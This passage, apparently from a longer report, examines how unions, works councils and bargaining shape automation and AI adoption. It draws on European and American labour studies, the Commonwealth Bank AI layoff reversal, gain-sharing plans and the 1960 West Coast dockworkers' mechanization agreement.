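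An earlier study of German regions, *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), also supports this. Wolfgang Dauth, Sebastian Findeisen and two colleagues found that robots did not increase existing manufacturing workers' risk of losing their jobs between 1994 and 2014. Manufacturing employment fell because fewer young people found jobs there. Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), in *Robots and Unions*, cite the German study's finding that workers exposed to robots were twice as likely to stay with their employer in regions with stronger unions. Findeisen and colleagues add that robots reduced employment mainly where unions were weak. This suggests that unions reduced total job losses rather than only shifting them from one group to another, although strongly unionised regions may also have had more successful manufacturers.

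The international evidence is less encouraging for newcomers. Haapanala and colleagues studied 27 European countries and the United States from 1998 to 2019. They set out two theories beforehand, one that strong unions protect the working class as a whole, and the other that they protect "insiders" who already have secure jobs, at the expense of outsiders. The results supported the second theory. As exposure to robots rose, industrial employment of young and less educated workers fell more in countries with stronger unions, while workers over 35 and those with degrees did best.

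As robots spread, unemployment among less educated people stayed constant in strongly unionised countries and fell in weakly unionised ones, where it had started higher. Many of the young people who did not get factory jobs must therefore have found other work, stayed in education or stopped looking. Countries with strong unions also tend to have different schools, employment law and unemployment insurance, so it is hard to attribute any of this to unions alone.

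*Technological Change and Unions* (Huetsch, 2024) argues that unions shift the effects of automation from older workers to those just entering the labour market, because they make layoffs costly for firms. A firm that expects to need fewer clerks in five years, and knows it will struggle to lay any off, has a reason to stop hiring them now. Unions could therefore speed up the overall movement of labour out of occupations that are being automated, even while slowing it for existing workers.

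There is a reasonable case for letting the losses fall on newcomers rather than existing workers. A 25-year-old who can't become a claims clerk can train for something else, while a 58-year-old clerk who loses the job may never find comparable work. The German results on age fit this. But newcomers may miss out on better-paid jobs for years, and if AI reduces entry-level hiring in many occupations at once, they may have no obvious alternative to train for.

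### When higher pay favours the machine

Higher dismissal costs discourage a firm from replacing workers, but higher pay encourages it. Suppose software that can do one clerk's work costs €45,000 a year. An insurer that pays clerks €42,000 will not buy it. If a union raises their pay to €47,000, the insurer would save €2,000 a year for each clerk it replaced. The raise would have made it profitable to adopt so-so automation, which displaces workers but raises productivity little.

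Kostøl and Svarstad (2023), in *Trade Unions and the Process of Technological Change*, found evidence that unions in Norway raised the wages of routine workers relative to those of non-routine workers, who earn more on average, and that this reduced the relative demand for routine workers. They used records of all Norwegian workplaces and workers from 2000 to 2014 and classified workers as routine or non-routine by how easily automation might replace them. To separate the effect of unions from other differences between workplaces, they used changes in the tax rules for union members, much as Dodini and colleagues did. Fafo's *Trade unions contribute to technological change in the workplace* describes the narrowing of pay differences as accelerating technological change.

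Kostøl and Svarstad also found that unions affected demand for routine workers even when relative wages were held constant. This gives some support to theories in which unions bargain over the number of jobs as well as pay, so firms employ more people than they would choose to at that wage. Unions may therefore have offset part of the effect of higher pay on demand for these workers. A fall in relative demand also does not mean that any routine worker lost a job, since a firm can reduce their share of its workforce by hiring more engineers.

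The German and Norwegian results conflict less than they seem to. German councils have considerable power over dismissals and little over pay, which is the better combination for protecting existing jobs. They did prevent pay cuts for routine workers, which by the Norwegian reasoning should have given employers more reason to replace those workers. Yet councils increased retention as much for routine workers as for others. The 3.5 percent difference in pay may have been too small to matter, or employers may have responded by hiring fewer routine workers, or they may take more than three years to respond.

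### Jobs that are harder to automate

Workers could also influence automation before anyone proposes a machine, by influencing how their employer designs jobs. Belloc, Burdin and colleagues (2021), in *Coevolution of Job Automation Risk and Workplace Governance*, argue that employers sometimes divide work into simple, repetitive tasks because this makes workers easier to supervise and replace. Such jobs are also easier to automate. If the insurer had one clerk enter dates, another check policy numbers and a third choose template letters, software could replace each of them more easily than a clerk who handles whole claims.

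In their model, representation and varied jobs reinforce each other. Representatives can offer the employer more effort from workers in return for more interesting work, and workers who enjoy their jobs have more reason to put time into representation. Workplaces therefore tend to have both representation and varied jobs, or neither. A firm can get stuck with neither even when the employer and workers would be better off with both. So-so automation then has a different cause than in the robot example. The employer simplified the work to control it and only later found that a machine could do it.

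Belloc and colleagues compared this model with data from the 2010 and 2015 waves of a European survey, each covering nearly 44,000 workers in 35 countries. Workers with some form of employee representation had jobs at lower risk of automation, judging by the tasks they reported, and the link was stronger for less educated workers. They make no causal claim, because their theory implies that representation and automation risk affect each other.

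The measure also estimates a job's risk of automation rather than whether an employer automates it. It treats complexity and variety as obstacles to automation, which made more sense in 2015 than it does now. AI systems can draft legal arguments and write software, so giving clerks whole claims to handle may protect their jobs less than it once would have.

### Layoffs attributed to AI

No published study appears to compare AI-related layoffs at workplaces with and without representation. One Australian case shows how representation might prevent a mistaken layoff. In 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs, saying that a new AI voice bot had reduced calls. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members reported that calls were increasing and that the bank was offering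 overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, complaining that the bank would not be open about call volumes.

The bank then reversed the cuts. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank's admission that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. Employees could keep their jobs, move to another role or leave. The workers knew something that the people planning the cuts had missed or ignored, and the union had a way to make the bank reconsider. But this is one case involving 45 jobs, and unions have more reason to publicise their victories than their defeats. The outcome might have been different if the bot had worked as well as the bank first claimed.

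Other employers may have made similar mistakes. Stan (2026), in *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced, and paying them less*, reports that the consultancy Forrester found 55 percent of employers regret laying people off for AI. Forrester expects employers to reverse half of these layoffs quietly, with the jobs moving abroad or returning at much lower pay. This regret suggests that many employers overestimated what the software could do, which the people doing the work are well placed to notice. Consulting them might not have helped, though, since a manager determined to cut costs can ignore good advice.

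In the United States, some workers have negotiated protections against AI but most have not, so it should become possible to compare the two groups. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with explicit AI provisions. Researchers could track job losses at newsrooms with and without such provisions, but they would have to account for the possibility that unions fought hardest for the provisions where cuts seemed most likely.

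Workers still attribute too few layoffs to AI to make such comparisons easy. Gallup found that 1 percent of laid-off American workers named AI as the primary cause in the first quarter of 2026, although workers may not know why their employer chose them. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research also sees little evidence that AI has reduced employment in the most exposed occupations. It cites a finding that firms' employment grew by 10 percent in the two years after they adopted enterprise AI, but growing firms may be more likely to buy it.

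Layoff figures would not capture any effect on hiring, and the German studies found that robots reduced employment through lower hiring. The evidence on AI and young workers is unsettled. In an August 2026 update to its study of American payroll records, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reported that the employment gaps between young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI shrink after accounting for education. Some of the diverging trends also began before generative AI was widely used. The researchers do not consider their paper, or any other single study, definitive.

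Even a works council that could prevent every dismissal might not prevent all job losses from automation. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates an economy that starts with 250 positions and in which firms can fill jobs with people or with AI workers costing 70 percent of a human wage. Introducing the AI workers reduces human employment by 12.2 jobs. When the model effectively bans dismissals, human employment still falls by 5.0 jobs, about two fifths of the original loss, because the AI workers apply for openings more often than people do and win many of them. These numbers depend on the model's assumptions, including the price of AI, so they are not a forecast.

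## Who receives the gains from automation

An employer that automates without dismissing anyone still has to decide who benefits from the savings. If an AI tool saves 10 percent of the hours of 200 people who each work 40 hours a week, it frees 800 hours a week. At a labour cost of €30 an hour, that time is worth €24,000 a week before the cost of the tool.

| Use of the 800 hours | Who gains most |
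|---|---|
| Employ 20 fewer people | Owners, who save €24,000 a week |
| Cut the week to 36 hours at the same weekly pay | Current workers, whose hourly pay rises by 11% |
| Produce 11% more with the same staff | Owners, if they can sell the extra output |
| Cut prices by a total of €24,000 a week | Customers |

The employer can also mix these, for example by moving to a 38-hour week and using the other 400 hours to clear a backlog. If it cuts the 20 jobs, the loss is borne by the workers it dismisses or, if it stops replacing people who leave, by the people it would otherwise have hired. Neither group is usually represented when a works council or union negotiates. In the German survey, managers reported using AI gains to improve products about twice as often as to cut staff, but they did not say how much of the gain went to each.

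### Ways to divide a saving

Workers with a say can claim part of the saving in several forms, and the form affects how both sides behave afterwards.

| What workers get | Incentive it creates |
|---|---|
| Higher hourly pay | Each job costs more to keep, so the next machine looks cheaper |
| A share of profits | Workers want the company to do well, but one person's effort barely changes the total |
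| A share of measured savings | Workers look for ways to save time or materials, and may neglect whatever the formula leaves out |
| Shorter hours at the same weekly pay | Workers have a reason to admit how much time the tool saves, but the employer gains little if it gives back every hour |
| Retraining | Workers can accept that a task will disappear, provided that the employer has other jobs for them |
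| A guaranteed income | The employer pays people whether or not they work, so it tries to find work for them |

Profit-sharing can give a company and its existing staff opposing interests in hiring. Martin Weitzman argued in *The Share Economy* (1984) that a company which pays people partly out of profits commits less fixed pay to each extra worker, so it has more reason to hire. Existing staff have less reason to want new colleagues, because they would have to share the profits with them. If a company shares €1 million among 200 people, each gets €5,000. If 20 leave and aren't replaced, the same €1 million gives the remaining 180 about €5,556 each.

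Plans that share measured savings with workers are called gain-sharing. Joseph Scanlon, an American steelworker and union official, developed the best-known plan in the 1930s. Committees of workers and managers collect suggestions, and everyone receives a bonus when payroll falls relative to the value of what they produce. Suppose the 200 people normally produce €600,000 of work a week on a payroll of €240,000, or 40 percent. With the AI tool, they produce €666,667 on the same payroll. The usual payroll for that much work would be €266,667, so the office has saved €26,667. If workers get three quarters of the saving, each receives €100 that week.

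The bonus formula credits workers with all the savings from a new tool, so companies with Scanlon plans usually revise the 40 percent ratio after a large investment. That is fair if the software produced all the savings, but much of the saving may come from workers who learned where it goes wrong. An employer that revises the ratio after every update will teach its staff to keep faster methods to themselves, as Frederick Taylor's pieceworkers did.

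### Do the plans raise productivity?

Roger Kaufman surveyed 112 companies that used Improshare, a plan that splits the value of saved hours between workers and the company. In *The Effects of Improshare on Productivity* (1992), he reported that productivity at the median company rose by about 8 percent in the first year and 17.5 percent by the third. However, the study had no comparison group, and companies whose plans had failed were probably less likely to answer the survey.

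Estimates for profit-sharing are smaller. In *Profit Sharing and Productivity* (1990), Weitzman and Douglas Kruse reviewed 16 statistical studies and found a median estimated productivity gain of 4.4 percent. Selection is a problem here too, because unprofitable companies have little reason to adopt profit-sharing.

Continental Airlines provides a better comparison. In 1995 it began paying each of its roughly 35,000 hourly employees $65 for every month it ranked among the top five American airlines for punctuality. *Firm-Wide Incentives and Mutual Monitoring at Continental Airlines* (Knez and Simester, 2001) compares airports where Continental used its own staff with airports where contractors did the work and got no bonus. Punctuality improved more where staff could earn the bonus. So a group bonus can work even when each person has a tiny effect on the result, perhaps because colleagues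 put pressure on one another. None of these studies concerns a technology that could do the workers' jobs, and a bonus as small as Continental's would not persuade many people to help introduce one.

### The West Coast docks

American dockworkers did agree to help with mechanization, at a much higher price. In October 1960, the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the Pacific Maritime Association, which bargained for the employers. The agreement covered ports from Bellingham, near the Canadian border, to San Diego, according to Waterfront Action's *The Mechanization and Modernization Agreement*.

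The union had spent decades winning rules that made work for its members. Gangs in a ship's hold had eight men, and typically four worked while four rested. When a pallet arrived by truck, dockworkers had to unload it and stack the cargo on another pallet before it could go aboard. For many goods, a sling load could weigh no more than 2,100 pounds. But trucks and railways were taking coastal cargo away from the ports. The union studied where the industry was heading and informally decided in 1957 to let employers buy out the rules, according to Keesling (1979) in *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends*.

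The Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) ended the double handling and cut the minimum hold gang to four, with extra men for cargo moved by hand. It kept the weight limit only where the method of work had not changed. An employer introducing a new method had to discuss staffing with the union, but if they disagreed, the employer could use its own numbers until an arbitrator ruled. Employers could also withhold up to $13,650 for each day that a port broke the agreement by stopping work.

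In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund, including $1.5 million from a trial agreement the year before. The fund paid for early retirement, lump sums at normal retirement, and death and disability benefits. It also guaranteed fully registered men 35 hours' pay a week if machines or the new rules reduced their work. The guarantee did not cover work lost to a fall in trade, and benefits would shrink if the fund ran short. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) adds that the settlement banned layoffs caused by automation and protected men against "individual speedup".

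Keesling's figures from the employers' association show what followed:

| | 1960 | 1966 | 1970 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tons handled per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 140 | 240 | 561 |
| Labour cost per hour (1960 = 100) | 100 | 143 | 168 | 376 |
| Labour cost per ton (1960 = 100) | 100 | 102 | 70 | 67 |
| Hours worked, millions | 23.8 | 26.7 | 19.7 | 12.0 |

Until 1966, labour cost per hour rose about as fast as productivity, so employers paid roughly the same per ton as before. They still gained, because ships spent less time in port and raising pay without the new methods would have cost them far more. Keesling cites an estimate that removing the old restrictions was worth a net $120 million to employers, about four times the fund. After 1966, labour cost per ton fell by a third even before adjusting for inflation, while hourly costs kept rising. By then, shippers and shipping companies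 were getting more of the gain.

The productivity index is rough because the mix of cargo changed, and Keesling warns that such figures do not measure the improvement precisely. But it agrees reasonably well with the economist Paul Hartman's estimates of a 20 percent rise by 1963 and 32 percent by 1964. Hartman attributed most of the early increase, which came before containers, to the end of the work rules.

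Growing trade made the deal easy to keep. Between 1960 and 1966 cargo grew so much that total hours rose, and the wage guarantee never paid out. The two sides divided the unused money among 8,726 fully registered men, who got $1,223 each. Just before hours began to fall, the two sides renewed the agreement with bigger retirement payments and no wage guarantee. By 1971 hours had fallen to little more than half their 1966 level, though a strike also closed the ports for part of that year. The strike lasted 134 days in all and was partly over a new guarantee. The men won a guarantee of 36 hours a week, which employers financed partly with a dollar-a-ton charge on certain container cargo.

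The number of registered men on the West Coast fell by about 10 percent between 1960 and 1970, from 16,002 to 14,381, compared with a fall of 35 percent on the East and Gulf coasts. Air Freight News (2023) took these figures from a history by Lincoln Fairley, the West Coast union's former research director, who also wrote that nobody had been laid off. The eastern union had taken a harder line. In 1962, according to *Bargaining and Dispute Settlement*, it refused to discuss other issues until employers dropped their demand to shrink New York's 20-man gangs, and a strike then closed the ports. Resistance evidently did not save the eastern jobs. But trade with Asia was growing quickly, so the western union might have lost fewer members than the eastern one under almost any contract.

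The guarantee covered only "present fully registered" men, known as A men, and their number could shrink as they retired. According to Wikipedia's *Mechanization and Modernization Agreement 1960*, if machines reduced the work, employers would first cut back on the partly registered B men and on casual workers, who had no claim to the benefits. Young people who might have become dockworkers in the 1970s had no claim either, and by 1977 the ports needed half as many hours of work as in 1960.

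Some A men also thought they had settled for too little. In *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, Carlsson and Stallone (1996), who interviewed a former officer of the San Francisco local, call the agreement a submission to speed-up that split the workforce into new layers. The complaint had some basis, because employers at first used their new freedom to have fewer men move heavier loads by hand, without buying the machines. In 1963 the union's president, Harry Bridges, demanded that employers mechanise faster, and in 1965 an arbitrator ordered them to provide more forklifts and winches (Air Freight News).

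An insurer's clerks would struggle to get a deal like the dockworkers'. The dockworkers had work rules they could give up in return, and they could close every port on the coast if employers broke their promises. Clerks seldom have a rule that requires the insurer to involve them in sending a letter. German works councils have the most similar power, since they can withhold consent to the software. A claims office is also unlikely to see its volume of work nearly triple in 17 years, as happened at the ports.

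### When a good wage attracts a machine

Winning higher pay can also make a job more likely to be automated. *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2025) studies jobs that pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for reasons other than skill or unpleasant conditions. Economists call this extra pay a rent. It can come from union bargaining, licensing rules, social norms, or an employer's wish to keep staff motivated.

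Suppose an employer pays a clerk €27 an hour, and she could earn €20 in another job, where she would produce €20 of value. Software could do her current work for €24 an hour. The employer saves €3 an hour by replacing her, and she loses €7. The economy is €4 worse off, because the software costs €24 and frees an hour of work worth only €20 elsewhere. If the employer had been paying her €20, it would not have bought the software.

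Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for this pattern in American data on 500 demographic groups from 1980 to 2016. In groups exposed to automation, wages fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles of the group's wage distribution, which is consistent with machines removing the better-paid jobs. Exposed workers also moved out of industries and occupations that paid a premium. On average, the jobs lost had paid about 35 percent more than the workers' alternatives. Automation accounts for 52 percent of the rise in wage inequality between groups, and lost premiums account for about a fifth of automation's contribution.

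They estimate that this waste cancelled 60 to 90 percent of the productivity gains from automation, but the estimate depends on some strong assumptions. They assume that automating a task cuts its cost by 30 percent, which would otherwise have raised productivity by 3 percent. If the lost jobs carried a premium of 35 percent, the gain shrinks to 0.3 percent. A premium of 20 percent would cancel about 60 percent of the gain, and at a premium of 50 percent, automation would have made the economy less productive. They also assume that premiums do not fall enough to save the jobs.

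Workers with bargaining power could make that assumption false. The clerk and her employer would both do better if she stayed at €23 an hour. She would earn €3 more than elsewhere, and the employer would save €4 instead of €3 with the software. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that their result does not hold where the two sides bargain efficiently over employment as well as pay. A union that negotiates only the wage, and lets the employer decide how many people to employ, makes the problem worse.

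Few unions will offer a pay cut to keep out a machine that the employer hasn't bought yet. They may find a profit share easier to accept, since part of the workers' income then falls outside the hourly wage that the employer compares with the price of software. A job guarantee protects jobs more directly, as German works councils' power over dismissals seems to have done when employers introduced robots. None of this helps once the software costs less than the clerk could earn elsewhere. If the software costs €15 an hour, she won't accept a wage low enough to compete with it, and the two sides then bargain over what she gets for leaving.

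There is little direct evidence that unions lead employers to automate more. *Automation, workers' skills and job satisfaction* cites earlier work by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which countries that were more unionised used more robots, possibly because unions raise labour costs. In the paper's own Norwegian data, union members were less afraid than other workers that a machine would replace them, perhaps because they were better protected or just more confident.

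### Closing the weaker workplaces

Higher pay can force workers out of a workplace, even if no machine replaces them, by making the business unprofitable. Whether that is a gain depends on where the workers go next.

*Do unions contribute to creative destruction?* (Dale-Olsen, 2021) examined Norwegian municipalities from 2003 to 2012. Workers may join unions because local business is bad, so to keep this from distorting the estimates, Dale-Olsen predicted each area's union growth from national trends and from where union members had lived in 1918. When local unionisation rose by 1 percent, productivity rose by about 0.175 percent and wages by 0.04 to 0.10 percent. Non-union workers' pay rose too, though by less. Production also came to use more capital, which is consistent with employers replacing expensive labour with equipment.

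More people also lost their jobs, mostly because workplaces closed, so the wage gain went to those who still had jobs. New workplaces opened as often as before, and the new ones were more productive. Dale-Olsen concludes that unions forced the weakest employers out of business and freed their workers to move to better employers. Fewer people moved onto unemployment or disability benefits, but more retired, so some of those who lost their jobs probably never worked again.

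The claim that the least productive firms closed is less certain than the rise in productivity. If they had closed, productivity near the bottom of the distribution should have risen, and it did not. The estimate for the firms that did close is too imprecise to show that they were poor performers. An earlier study, Bryson and Dale-Olsen's *A Tale of Two Countries*, found that Norwegian unions made closure more likely at high-wage workplaces and less likely at low-wage ones, which fits poorly with the idea that unions weed out weak employers.

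Productivity can also rise without closures. Barth, Bryson and Dale-Olsen, in *Union Density, Productivity, and Wages*, used changes in the tax treatment of union dues and found that productivity and wages rose within Norwegian firms as more of their workers joined unions. The wage gain was larger at more productive firms, so workers there seem to have taken a share of the firm's surplus.

### AI gains in pay and hours

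So far, the time that AI saves workers has brought them little in higher pay or shorter hours. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official pay records. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their working time on average, but their earnings and recorded hours did not change, and the study ruled out effects larger than 1 percent. The saved time must have gone into more or better work, or into an easier day. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when AI tools could do far less than they can now, so the gains available to share were small.

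Some recent agreements connect AI to pay. The contract that American video game performers ratified in July 2025 sets minimum payments for using a digital replica of a performer, so a studio must pay performers when it generates new dialogue from their voices. In September 2025 the Korean chipmaker SK hynix agreed with its union to put 10 percent of annual operating profit into bonuses and to remove the cap on them. Much of that profit comes from memory chips for AI, so workers share the proceeds of sales to AI companies rather than the savings from automating their own jobs. Hyundai's talks about monthly salaries deal more directly with automation, because they concern pay that workers could lose to robots.

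The evidence for shorter hours is better, but it does not concern AI. In a study published in 2025, Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations that tried a four-day week without cutting pay. After six months, burnout had fallen and job satisfaction had risen compared with employees at 12 organisations that had not changed their hours. The organisations in the trial had volunteered, and presumably expected to cope with the shorter week. No published trial appears to have made shorter hours or higher pay depend on a measured saving from AI. An employer running such a scheme would have to decide how to measure the saving, and clerks who expected a shorter week in return would have a better reason to report it honestly than they have had in any survey.

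### People outside the firm

A works council answers to the workers who elect it. If the office with 200 workers uses its AI tool to cut prices, a rival without the tool may lose customers and dismiss staff, and nobody in the first office has a duty to consider them. Contractors, such as the airport workers who got no bonus from Continental, are in a similar position. Competition also limits the gains available to share. If every insurer buys the same software, most of the saving may go to policyholders through lower premiums before any union can claim it.

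Industry-wide bargaining covers more workers than bargaining at a single company, because it includes those at rival companies. In Norway, even non-union workers gained from it. But it leaves out people who never get a job in the industry. The dockworkers' union, for example, collected a container charge from every employer on a coast and spent the money on a closed list of members.

Taxes can collect part of the gain from automation, including from companies with no union and owners who employ hardly anyone. Governments could start by making the tax system less favourable to machines. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020) that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5 percent, but equipment and software at about 5 percent after the 2017 reforms. That gap gives employers a reason to automate even when doing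 so doesn't lower the cost to society. A special tax on automation would be harder to design, because tax officials can't easily tell whether a program assists a clerk or replaces her. It would also fall on machines that save far more than workers lose.

Public insurance can also pay people whose employer has closed, because a state can spread the risk over the whole economy. An employer's promise is worth least when the employer is failing, and the dockworkers' benefits would have shrunk if the fund had run short. One form of public insurance, wage insurance, makes up part of the difference when someone who has lost a job takes a worse-paid one. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, studies an American scheme for older workers who lost their jobs because of trade. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the following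 years.

That scheme required proof that foreign trade had cost people their jobs. A similar test for AI would exclude many of the workers it was meant to help, since a clerk whose employer stops replacing staff who leave, or loses business to an automated rival, may never learn that software was the reason. Insurance against job loss from any cause would cover her without that proof, but it would not give her any say over the software while she still had the job.
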